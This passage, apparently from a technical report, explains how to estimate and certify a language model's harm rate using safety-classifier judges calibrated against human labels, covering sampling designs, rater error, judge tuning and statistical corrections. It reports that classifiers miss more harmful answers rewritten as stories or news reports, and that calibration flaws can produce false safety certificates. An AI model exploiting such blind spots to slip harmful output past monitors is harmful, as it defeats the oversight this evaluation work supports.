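The human-labeled set has to include outputs from the exact model that the certificate covers, sampled with the same settings. Reusing labels for an earlier model's outputs saves money but isn't enough, because a judge's error rates depend on the outputs it evaluates. Those rates can change when a model is trained against the judge, or when outputs differ in style or subject.

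To isolate the effect of style, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels on the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed which answers people considered harmful. Four safety classifiers then labelled every version. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed.

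| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful answers (36%) in the story style, compared with 6 of 50 (12%) in the original style. Llama Guard 3 did no worse on harmful answers in any style, so the effect depends on the judge. With only 50 harmful answers behind each percentage, WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is weak evidence, but the HarmBench classifier's rise is hard to attribute to chance. A developer who measured that classifier on the original answers would expect it to miss about 14 harmful outputs for every 100 it caught, but on the stories it missed about 56 for every 100 caught.

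*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests on various topics to four open-weight models, then compared four judges with human labels. On 2,746 outputs, balanced so that half were harmful, the judges did little better than chance, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On direct requests with no attack, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for outputs from Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied by topic. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, though some of that gain comes from choosing the requests after seeing the results.

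The paper contains two numerical errors. Its team labelled 2,370 outputs and hired workers labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642, but one passage gives 6,442. The paper also gives the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total, when they are 22%. The lower figure is consistent with the scores. People scored outputs from 1 to 5, scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and higher scores were progressively rarer, so at most 60% of outputs could have been harmful.

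### Why labelling only flagged outputs hides missed harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports near-chance accuracy for judges, but only on outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. StrongREJECT screened every output, and people labelled only the flagged ones because most attacks fail and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The reported accuracy therefore does not describe how the judges would do on all of the models' outputs.

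This design works well for finding out how many reported attacks really succeeded. Of the flagged outputs that people labelled, 22% were harmful, which is StrongREJECT's precision on that mix of attacks and models. But the screening removed the refusals that most judges would have labelled correctly, and the harmless outputs that remained were all StrongREJECT's false alarms. People also never labelled the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT failed to flag, so the labels can't be used to estimate how much harm it missed.

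Medical researchers call this problem partial verification. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, giving the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive makes the first test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those biopsies find disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those find disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsies represent 400 patients, so about 50 people with normal scans probably have the disease. Scaling up the 75 biopsies in the abnormal group to all 100 patients gives about 67 cases, so the corrected sensitivity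 is 67/117, or 57%.

In the running example, suppose people labelled all 2,655 flagged outputs, far more than the budget allows. They would find the 1,200 harmful outputs that the judge caught, which would show that its precision is 45% and that the harm rate is at least 2.4%. Without labels on the outputs the judge passed, the harm rate could still be almost anything above that.

### What 1,000 random labels can measure

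A simple random sample avoids partial verification because every output has the same chance of getting a label. Its weakness is that harm is rare, so the estimate of sensitivity rests on only about 30 harmful outputs. With a true sensitivity of 0.80, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{30}} = 0.14.$$

Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 246 harmful outputs, and therefore about 8,200 random labels. General advice on sample sizes can mislead here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study. That may be enough for essay scores, but 30 random outputs from this model would include no harmful ones about 40% of the time.

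The wide margin on sensitivity matters a lot if the developer uses the bound $\theta\le p/q_1$, and less if the developer uses a test that includes both error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for such a test, in which the uncertainty in sensitivity counts in proportion to the harm limit. With a 4% limit and 1,000 random labels, sensitivity contributes 0.29 percentage points of standard error and the false-alarm rate contributes 0.53. Searching for extra harmful outputs to label would reduce only the contribution from sensitivity.

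### Dividing the labels by the judge's verdict

The developer can do better by sampling flagged and passed outputs separately, a method called stratified sampling. People label $n_F$ random flagged outputs and $n_P$ random passed ones. If $\hat h_F$ and $\hat h_P$ are the shares they find harmful, the estimated harm rate is

$$\hat\theta = w_F\hat h_F + w_P\hat h_P,$$

where $w_F$ and $w_P$ are the shares of all outputs that the judge flagged and passed. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, call this the stratified human mean. The judge only sorts outputs into groups, and human labels determine the harm rate within each group. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

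The weights are essential. If 260 of the 1,000 labels go to flagged outputs, about 122 of the labelled outputs will be harmful, and an unweighted average would give a harm rate of 12%.

To choose the division, let $s=\sqrt{h(1-h)}$ be the standard deviation of the true labels within a group. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{w_F^2s_F^2}{n_F}+\frac{w_P^2s_P^2}{n_P}.$$

One more label in a group reduces the variance by about $w^2s^2/n^2$. In the best division, this reduction is the same for both groups, because otherwise moving a label from one group to the other would lower the variance. Each group should therefore get labels in proportion to $w\times s$, a rule known as Neyman allocation.

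| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs ($w$) | 5.31% | 94.69% |
| Share harmful ($h$) | 45.2% | 0.63% |
| Standard deviation ($s$) | 0.498 | 0.079 |
| $w\times s$ | 0.0264 | 0.0751 |
| Share of human labels | 26% | 74% |

With 260 labels on flagged outputs and 740 on passed ones, the standard error is $(0.0264+0.0751)/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.32 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.54 points, and reducing that to 0.32 would take about 2,800 labels. Estimating the weights from the 50,000 judge labels adds almost nothing to the error.

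The exact division of labels between flagged and passed outputs is not critical. An even split gives a standard error of 0.36 points, and labelling the groups in proportion to their size, with 53 labels on flagged outputs, gives 0.44. Assigning 800 labels to flagged outputs would cancel the whole benefit, because the remaining 200 would be too few to estimate the harm rate precisely in the much larger passed group.

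The developer doesn't know $h_F$ and $h_P$ in advance but can estimate them roughly from a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* first labels ten outputs from each group, then uses the results to divide the remaining budget. In this example, the ten passed outputs would usually all be harmless, so their estimated standard deviation would be zero and the passed group, which contains all the missed harm, would get no more labels. To prevent this, the method adds 0.5 to the number of harmful outputs in each group's pilot sample and 1 to the sample size, so zero out of ten becomes 0.5/11. About 12% of the labels would then go to flagged outputs instead of 26%, and the standard error would rise only to about 0.35 points.

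Judges often do better on some topics than on others, so the developer can also group outputs by topic. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing labels unevenly among groups helps most when the judge predicts human ratings well for some groups and poorly for others. But too many groups would leave each with only a few labels.

Stratifying improves the estimated harm rate much more than the estimated sensitivity. The 740 passed outputs contain only about five harmful ones but could easily contain two or eight by chance, which would change the estimated sensitivity to about 90% or 70%. The margin of error for sensitivity remains about 0.14, and no other division of the 1,000 labels would reduce it much. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where the corrected sensitivity is 87% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans reveal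 one missed case and 77% if they reveal two.

Sampling flagged and passed outputs separately also improves an exact upper bound less than the standard error suggests. Suppose people find 118 harmful outputs among 260 flagged and 5 among 740 passed. If the developer calculates an exact bound for each group with a 2.5% chance of error, then adds the two bounds weighted by each group's share of all outputs, the result is about 4.2%. This is slightly worse than the 4.05% from finding 30 harmful outputs in a simple random sample of 1,000. A normal approximation gives 3.6%, but it is unreliable when the estimate of missed harm comes from only five outputs. The developer should choose a valid method for the bound before counting on needing fewer labels.

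### Labelling where the judge is unsure

Many judges return a score or a probability, so a developer can go further and choose a labelling probability for each output. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) introduced a method that concentrates human labels where the model is uncertain. If output $i$ has labelling probability $\pi_i$, judge prediction $f_i$ and human label $Y_i$, the estimate from $N$ outputs is

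$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i+(Y_i-f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labels the output and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes each labelled output stand for the similar ones that nobody read, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind.

The method can fail badly when the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose the judge predicts 0 for a harmful output, and the output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being labelled. If a person labels it, it counts as 1,000 harmful outputs, which would raise the estimated harm rate among 50,000 outputs by two percentage points. If nobody labels any output like it, the estimate will probably be too low.

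*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reduces this risk by mixing active sampling with uniform sampling. With an even mix and a budget of 1,000 labels for 50,000 outputs, every output has at least a 1% chance of being labeled, and the output above would add only about 0.2 points. The method chooses the mix using estimates of the judge's errors and allows for mistakes in those estimates. In large samples, if the error estimates are good enough, the result is no worse than either active or uniform sampling alone. In the paper's test on a political survey, ordinary active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, while the mixture did better than both.

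Simple stratification is a stronger baseline than uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues tested an adapted version of the robust method on 19 question-answering systems with complete human labels. The adapted method beat uniform sampling for 18 systems, but it beat simple stratification, which sampled proportionally from ten score groups, for only four.

Another experiment used the judge's stated uncertainty to divide labels among the score groups. Mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than with proportional sampling. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people approved only 77% of those answers.

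Liu and colleagues improved the estimates for most of the 19 systems by using a pilot to choose the division and keeping it close to the one based on scores. But the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. One difficulty is that the pilot labels influence where the remaining labels go and also count toward the final estimate. Intervals that miss the true value more often than stated are not acceptable for a certificate. In the running example, the pilot uses only 20 labels, so the developer can leave them out of the final estimate.

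Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups. When harm is rare, that leaves very few labels for flagged outputs, so giving them a fixed share of about a quarter of the labels is probably better. Either way, the developer should sample the passed outputs at random and give them most of the labels.

### How small human errors distort a low harm rate

The calculations so far assume that people make no mistakes. If raters mislabel 1% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, the harm rate they report for the fine-tuned model is

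$$0.03\times0.99+0.97\times0.01=3.9\%.$$

With a 2% error rate in the labels, a true harm rate of about 3% appears to be 4.9%. Nearly all of the distortion comes from harmless outputs labeled harmful, because there are 32 harmless outputs for every harmful one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes how errors in the reference labels generally make a rare condition look more common than it is and a very common one look less common.

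Raters' mistakes also make the judge look worse than it is. If their errors are independent of the judge's, the judge's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 61% when raters err 1% of the time and to 49% when they err 2%. Many of the apparent misses would be harmless outputs that the judge correctly passed but raters labeled harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them, which is a low error rate by ordinary standards. That may be good enough when 22% of the outputs are harmful, but in a sample with 3% harm, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce more mistaken "harmful" labels than correct ones.

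In principle, the developer can correct for rater error. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas that recover the true number of cases from the sensitivity and specificity of the reference labels. Applied to a reported harm rate of 3.94% and a rater error rate of 1%, the correction is

$$\frac{0.0394-0.01}{0.98}=3.0\%.$$

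If the developer wrongly believes that raters err 2% of the time, the corrected result is 2.0%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of rater error, so improving the labels is safer.

If three raters each erred independently 2% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong only about 0.12% of the time, but it would triple the labelling work. It would take less work to send an output to two more raters only when the first rater calls it harmful. In the stratified sample, about 140 of the 1,000 outputs would need these extra ratings. They would remove most of the false alarms but would not find any harm that the first rater missed.

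Raters may miss a larger share of harmful outputs when harm is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target. Making targets rare raised the miss rate from 10% to as much as 30–40%. But when people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead them to count weaker examples as targets. Harm labelling resembles both tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would dominate. If raters missed 30% of harmful outputs, a true rate of 3% would appear as 2.1%, and the model could pass a test it should fail.

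Mixing flagged and passed outputs in one queue should help, because about 12% of the stratified sample is harmful. Raters should not see the judge's verdict, which might influence their own. The developer can also add outputs known to be harmful, count how many the raters miss, and exclude all the added outputs from the harm estimate.

### When raters disagree about harm

Some disagreements are not mistakes. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, studied harms to people with disabilities. Two annotators with relevant experience labelled each of 525 outputs, and they disagreed on 143 of them, or 27.2%. A fifth rater then settled the disputes, calling 57 of the disputed outputs harmful. The published counts imply very different harm rates depending on how one treats disagreement:

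| Rule | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Both raters must call the output harmful | 12.8% |
| Leave out disputed outputs | 17.5% |
| The fifth rater decides disputes | 23.6% |
| Average the two raters' labels | 26.4% |
| One rater is enough | 40.0% |

Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, because every row uses the same outputs and original labels. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a contested subject, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary traffic. It can be just as common in other borderline material. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of prompts received a different safe-or-harmful label when someone relabelled them, but the prompts came from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

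Hiring experts to label outputs doesn't guarantee that their labels will agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes the disagreement to their different professional frameworks, so more careful reading would not resolve it.

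The right response depends on why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes failures to follow the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. An annotator who labels a safe refusal as harmful because the request was dangerous has misunderstood the task, and a second reading can correct that. If the guidelines don't say how to treat dangerous advice in fiction, the developer has to decide and then relabel the affected outputs. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that some annotators made another kind of task error, flagging alarming language, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without applying the written definition of harm.

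When raters disagree because their values differ, the rule for resolving the disagreement becomes part of the definition of harm. The developer could define the harm rate as the probability that a randomly chosen qualified rater would call a random output harmful. One randomly assigned rater per output is enough to estimate this rate without bias, so any extra budget can go toward labelling more outputs. The developer could instead count an output as harmful if an expert adjudicator says so. That may be a better standard, but it gives one person's views a lot of weight. In *DisaBench*, the adjudicator's decisions added 57 harmful outputs to the 67 that both annotators had agreed on.

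Dropping disputed outputs is harder to defend because it changes the population the certificate covers and removes many of the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Forcing raters to choose one label can also hide real ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes letting them select every label they consider reasonable, including both "yes" and "no". The developer could then report one harm rate that counts ambiguous outputs as harmful and another that counts them as harmless. A model that meets its limit on the first rate also meets it on the second.

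The developer has to set this rule in advance, like the rest of the harm standard. An adjudicator should not know which model wrote an output or how the judge labelled it, especially if their decision could determine whether the model passes.

### Keeping judge tuning separate

The calibration set can measure the judge's error rates fairly only if the developer has not used it to improve the judge. Suppose the judge misses 6 of the 30 harmful outputs in a random sample. The developer reads those six and adds a sentence to the judge's instructions for each one. When rerun, the judge catches all 30, but it may still catch only about 80% of new harmful outputs. Arawjo warns that even informal tuning, such as looking at a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt, makes the judge's error look smaller than it is.

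Choosing among prompts causes the same problem, even if the developer never reads the outputs. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true sensitivity of 80% and their errors are independent. On 30 harmful outputs, the best prompt would catch about 28 on average, for an apparent sensitivity of 92%. Real prompts share many errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it would still favour certification. Choosing the judge model, setting its threshold, and deciding whether to combine several judges carry the same risk.

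Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on completely separate data, either from a pilot or from a random split made before anyone looks at the labels. When harm is rare, splitting leaves few harmful outputs for either tuning or calibration. Setting aside 300 of the 1,000 random labels would provide only about nine harmful outputs for tuning and leave about 21 for calibration.

Tuning data doesn't have to represent the final model's outputs. Old labels from earlier models, red-teaming results and public data sets are all suitable, and they usually contain far more harmful outputs than a random sample would. The developer can use them to choose the judge and its instructions, freeze both, and only then draw the 1,000 outputs for calibration. If the judge is too inaccurate, the developer can still estimate the harm rate from the human labels alone. If the developer revises the judge at that point,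 they must collect a new set of labels to measure its accuracy.

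## Correcting a harm rate with the judge's error rates

Once the developer has frozen the judge and collected 1,000 human labels, they can use the labels to estimate how often the judge raises false alarms and how often it misses harm. With these two error rates, they can calculate an estimate of the harm rate from the judged rate. Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

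### Working back from the judged rate

The judged rate is $p=(1-q_0)+J\theta$. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}$$

The hats mark estimates. The judged rate comes from the 50,000 judge labels, and the sensitivity and specificity come from the calibration set. In the running example, the judge flags 5.31% of outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 3%, so the corrected rate is (5.31% − 3%)/0.77, or 3%. The correction removes all of the bias if the error rates are right.

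Small errors in the judge's estimated error rates can make the corrected harm rate far off. If the calibration set gave a specificity of 96% instead of 97%, the corrected harm rate would be 1.7%. At 98%, it would be 4.2%. Sensitivity matters less here, since estimating it at 90% instead of 80% would lower the corrected rate only to 2.7%.

The estimator returns a negative harm rate whenever the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds the judged rate. For a model with a true harm rate of 0.3%, this would happen in roughly 30% of calibration sets of 1,000. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero in such cases. A corrected rate of 0% may therefore mean only that the calibration set contained more false alarms than usual.

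### Why the correction can be less precise than counting

The variance of the estimator combines the uncertainty in all three estimates. With $n$ judge labels and a calibration set of $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless outputs, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

In the running example, $n$ is 50,000, $m_0$ is 970 and $m_1$ is 30. The square root of the bracket is 0.58 percentage points, and dividing by 0.77 raises the standard error to 0.76 points. The share of harmful outputs among the same 1,000 human labels has a standard error of only 0.54 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge's 50,000 labels.

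This happens because the correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the harm rate directly from the 30 harmful outputs among the 1,000 sampled at random. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 83% of the variance in the bracket and the judge labels for only 3%, so adding more judge labels would hardly help.

J predicts this precision poorly when harm is rare. The next table applies the formula to several judges, with a true harm rate of 3% and the same numbers of labels. The judge in the second row produced the earlier false certificate, and the judge in the fourth row has the error rates of the HarmBench classifier.

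| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error with known error rates | Standard error with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.13 points | 0.76 points |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.11 points | 0.59 points |
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.09 points | 0.31 points |
| 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.21 points | 1.43 points |

The fourth judge has the highest J and by far the worst precision. The second misses half the harm, but its error rates are easier to correct for because it raises few false alarms. A developer choosing a judge for this purpose should therefore care most about specificity.

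One way to raise specificity is to count an output as flagged only if two judges flag it. If two judges like the one in the example made independent errors, the pair would have a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.9991. J would fall from 0.77 to 0.64, but the standard error would also fall, from 0.76 to 0.45 points. Real judges share errors, so the gain would be smaller.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$ and judge labels are unlimited, it has the lower variance when

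$$\theta(1-\theta)\ge\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

For the correction to be more precise than a direct count of the human labels, both of the judge's error rates have to be below about 15% when the harm rate is 50%, and below about 2.7% when it is 3%. These limits don't depend on the number of human labels, because extra labels improve both estimates at the same rate.

### An interval and an allocation rule

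Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from the variance formula, following earlier work on screening tests. They first add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, so a judge that catches 24 of 30 harmful outputs counts as catching 25 of 32. This keeps the estimated error rate above zero even when the judge makes no mistakes on a small sample. They make a similar adjustment to the judged rate and shift the centre of the interval slightly.

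For the running example, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 4.6%, while an exact interval from the human labels alone runs from 2.0% to 4.3%. A certificate needs only an upper bound, which is about 4.3% from a one-sided version of the corrected interval and 4.05% from the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 (in their convention, "positive" means correct), using 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. An interval around the raw judged rate almost never did, except near the rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. However, each simulated calibration set had 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, while a random sample of 200 outputs at a 3% harm rate would contain only about six harmful ones.

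They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini served as the judge. The intervals contained the true preference rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be far too wide for a harm limit of a few percent.

To shorten the interval, Lee and colleagues choose how many harmful and harmless outputs the calibration set contains. They label a small pilot, for example ten of each kind, estimate the two error rates and then aim for

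$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

In the running example, this rule gives about 126 harmful and 874 harmless outputs. The standard error would be 0.75 points, practically the same as the 0.76 from a random sample. An even split of 500 and 500 would raise the standard error to 0.97 points, because it would measure specificity on too few harmless outputs.

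The rule is also hard to follow, because nobody knows which outputs are harmful until people have labelled them. Finding 126 harmful outputs by random sampling would take about 4,200 labels. Taking the harmful outputs only from flagged ones would bring back the problem of partial verification.

### Calibrating on a different set of outputs

The correction is more useful when the human labels don't come from a random sample of the model's outputs. Suppose the developer has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless outputs from earlier models, all with human labels. The developer can't estimate the new model's harm rate by counting the harmful outputs in this set, but can use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates. The corrected estimate for the new model would then have a standard error of 0.33 percentage points.

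Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of positive outputs differs between the calibration and test sets. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but the other estimators became biased, including the difference estimator behind prediction-powered inference, which the next section covers.

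The result depends on one assumption, that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets:

$$\Pr(\text{judge's verdict}\mid\text{true label})\ \text{is the same for calibration and test outputs.}$$

If two sets differ in more than their share of harm, this assumption effectively requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the output is harmful. The simulation satisfies it by construction, but real judges often don't. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, for example, a change of style alone tripled the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed.

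Red-teaming data can cause trouble in both directions. If its harmful outputs are more blatant than usual, the judge might catch 95% of them instead of 80%, and the corrected harm rate in the example would be 2.5%. The harmless outputs are a bigger problem. Replies to hostile prompts often discuss dangerous subjects even when they refuse, so the judge may raise more false alarms on them. If it passed only 95% of them, instead of the 97% it passes on ordinary outputs, the developer would subtract 5 points from the judged rate instead of 3. The corrected harm rate would be

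$$\frac{0.0531-0.05}{0.75}=0.4\%,$$

when the true rate is 3%. The small standard error would make this wrong answer look reliable.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and other factors can influence a judge. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of outputs, such as short and long ones, correcting each group's harm rate and then averaging the results. This would account for differences that the developer thought to measure, but 30 harmful outputs are too few to divide among groups.

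### Testing a limit in terms of the judged rate

A certificate doesn't require an estimate of the harm rate, only a decision about whether it is below the limit. The test that Feng and colleagues propose in *Noisy but Valid* therefore runs the correction in the other direction. It converts the harm limit α into the judged rate that a model exactly at the limit would have:

$$\hat\alpha'=(1-\hat q_0)+\hat J\alpha$$

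The test then lowers this figure to allow for sampling error in the judge labels and in the two estimated error rates. For a 5% risk of false certification, the model passes if its judged rate is below

$$c=\hat\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat\alpha'(1-\hat\alpha')}{n}+\alpha^2\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}}.$$

This avoids dividing by an estimate of J, which is unstable when J is near zero. Here are the results for two limits in the running example:

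| Harm limit | Equivalent judged rate | After the allowance | Observed judged rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.85% | 5.8% | 5.31% | passes |
| 4% | 6.08% | 5.1% | 5.31% | fails |

The raw judged rate exceeds both limits, so the model passes at 5% only because the test translates the limit first.

These results assume that the judge's error rates in the calibration set equal its true error rates. If we allow for chance, Feng and colleagues' formula for the test's power implies that the model would pass the 5% limit about 77% of the time and the 4% limit about 35% of the time. With an exact test on the 1,000 human labels alone, the model would pass the 5% limit about 94% of the time and the 4% limit a little less than half the time.

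### When the test beats human labels alone

Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a model that deserves it if and only if

$$J^2>\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\alpha^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{\theta}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{1-\theta}\right].$$

For the example with a 5% limit, the left side is 0.59 and the right side is 1.39. To meet the condition, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.5% at its present sensitivity, or a sensitivity of nearly 100% at its present specificity.

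The condition becomes harder to meet as the model gets safer. Feng and colleagues also say that a moderately imperfect judge may be enough to certify a very safe model. Both statements are true because a very safe model is easier to certify by any method, but the improvement is greater for counting human labels than for the judge-based test.

The main simulation used conditions much more favorable to judges: a 25% limit on the failure rate, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The judge-based test beat human labels when sensitivity was high and false alarms were few. Another simulation held sensitivity at 95% and raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 75%. The risk of false certification stayed below 5%, but the judge no longer gave any advantage by the time the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

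Feng and colleagues then ran the test on three public data sets, drawing new samples 1,000 times for each setting. For Jigsaw (toxic comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), they certified small language models used as classifiers, so a "failure" was a misclassified text, not a harmful output. The SafeRLHF test came closer to certifying a harm rate, because human labels marked responses from Alpaca-7B as safe or unsafe. Models including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B served as judges.

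The tests kept false certification at about the chosen 5%. On SafeRLHF, the judge-based test did considerably better than the test based on human labels when the judge was reliable. Prediction-powered tests usually did better still, especially with poor judges. These results support the method for models that fail as often as Alpaca-7B, but they provide little evidence about limits of a few percent.

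None of the practical methods came close to matching a test that used the judge's true error rates. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". In the running example, a developer who knew those rates could certify that the model's harm rate is below 3.5% about 98% of the time. The gap comes from the calibration set, so extra judge labels cannot close it.

### What the 5% guarantee covers

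The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* promises control of false certification in finite samples. The theorem is weaker. It limits the probability to

$$\delta+O\!\left(n^{-1/2}+m_1^{-1/2}+m_0^{-1/2}\right),$$

which means the chosen level plus extra terms that shrink as the three samples grow. The theorem gives no numerical limit on those terms. With 30 harmful outputs, $m_1^{-1/2}$ is 0.18, so the theorem alone cannot establish that the risk is near 5%.

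The excess can be large. Suppose a model's harm rate is just above a 3% limit, and a judge catches 95% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. About 21% of the time, the judge will catch all 30 harmful outputs in the calibration set. The estimated sensitivity is then 100%, and the formula makes no allowance for uncertainty in that estimate because $\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)$ is zero. With 50,000 judge labels, the model passes in most of these cases, and the overall risk of false certification is about 14%. The one-sided version of Lee and colleagues' interval, which counts 30 out of 30 as 31 out of 32, would reduce the risk to below 2% in this example.

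Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose accuracy when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare. They suggest exact Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy. A developer could calculate an upper bound $p_U$ on the judged rate and lower bounds $q_L$ on sensitivity and $f_L$ on the false-alarm rate, each with a third of the allowed error. As long as $q_L$ exceeds $p_U$, the harm rate is then at most

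$$\frac{p_U-f_L}{q_L-f_L}.$$

This bound is valid without a normal approximation, but in the running example it is about 6.2%, which is much less useful than the 4.05% bound from human labels alone.

The 5% is also an average over many possible calibration sets, not the risk with the particular set a developer has drawn. In the example with the perfect score, the model passes about 63% of the time when the judge has caught all 30 harmful outputs in the calibration set. If the developer reuses that set for another model, such as the reference, the same mistake carries over.

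Feng and colleagues describe a false certificate of this kind. A classifier misjudged 41% of tweets, above the limit of 30%. In a calibration set of only 25 tweets, the judge appeared to have a false-alarm rate of 53%. The test therefore converted the 30% limit into a limit of 67% on the judged rate, and the classifier passed with a judged rate of about 45%. In three other calibration sets for the same classifier and judge, the estimated false-alarm rates were 0%, 8% and 16%.

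### Adding bounds on the judge's errors

A developer may already know something about the judge, for instance that it almost never flags more than 5% of harmless outputs as harmful. Feng and colleagues used such knowledge to set a range for the judge's error rates, and moved any estimate outside the range to its nearest end. This made deserving models more likely to pass, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. But their tightest ranges lay within 1% to 5% of the judge's true error rates, which a real developer would not know. They warn that a wrong range can raise the risk of false certification.

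*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the bounds into the estimate itself. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed labels most probable. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of human-labelled outputs with human label $a$ and judge label $b$, where 1 means harmful. Let $\tilde n_1$ and $\tilde n_0$ be the numbers of other outputs that the judge flagged and passed. The method maximizes

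$$\begin{aligned}\ell={}&n_{11}\log(\theta q_1)+n_{10}\log(\theta(1-q_1))\\&+n_{01}\log((1-\theta)(1-q_0))+n_{00}\log((1-\theta)q_0)\\&+\tilde n_1\log p+\tilde n_0\log(1-p),\end{aligned}$$

while keeping $q_1$ and $q_0$ within their bounds.

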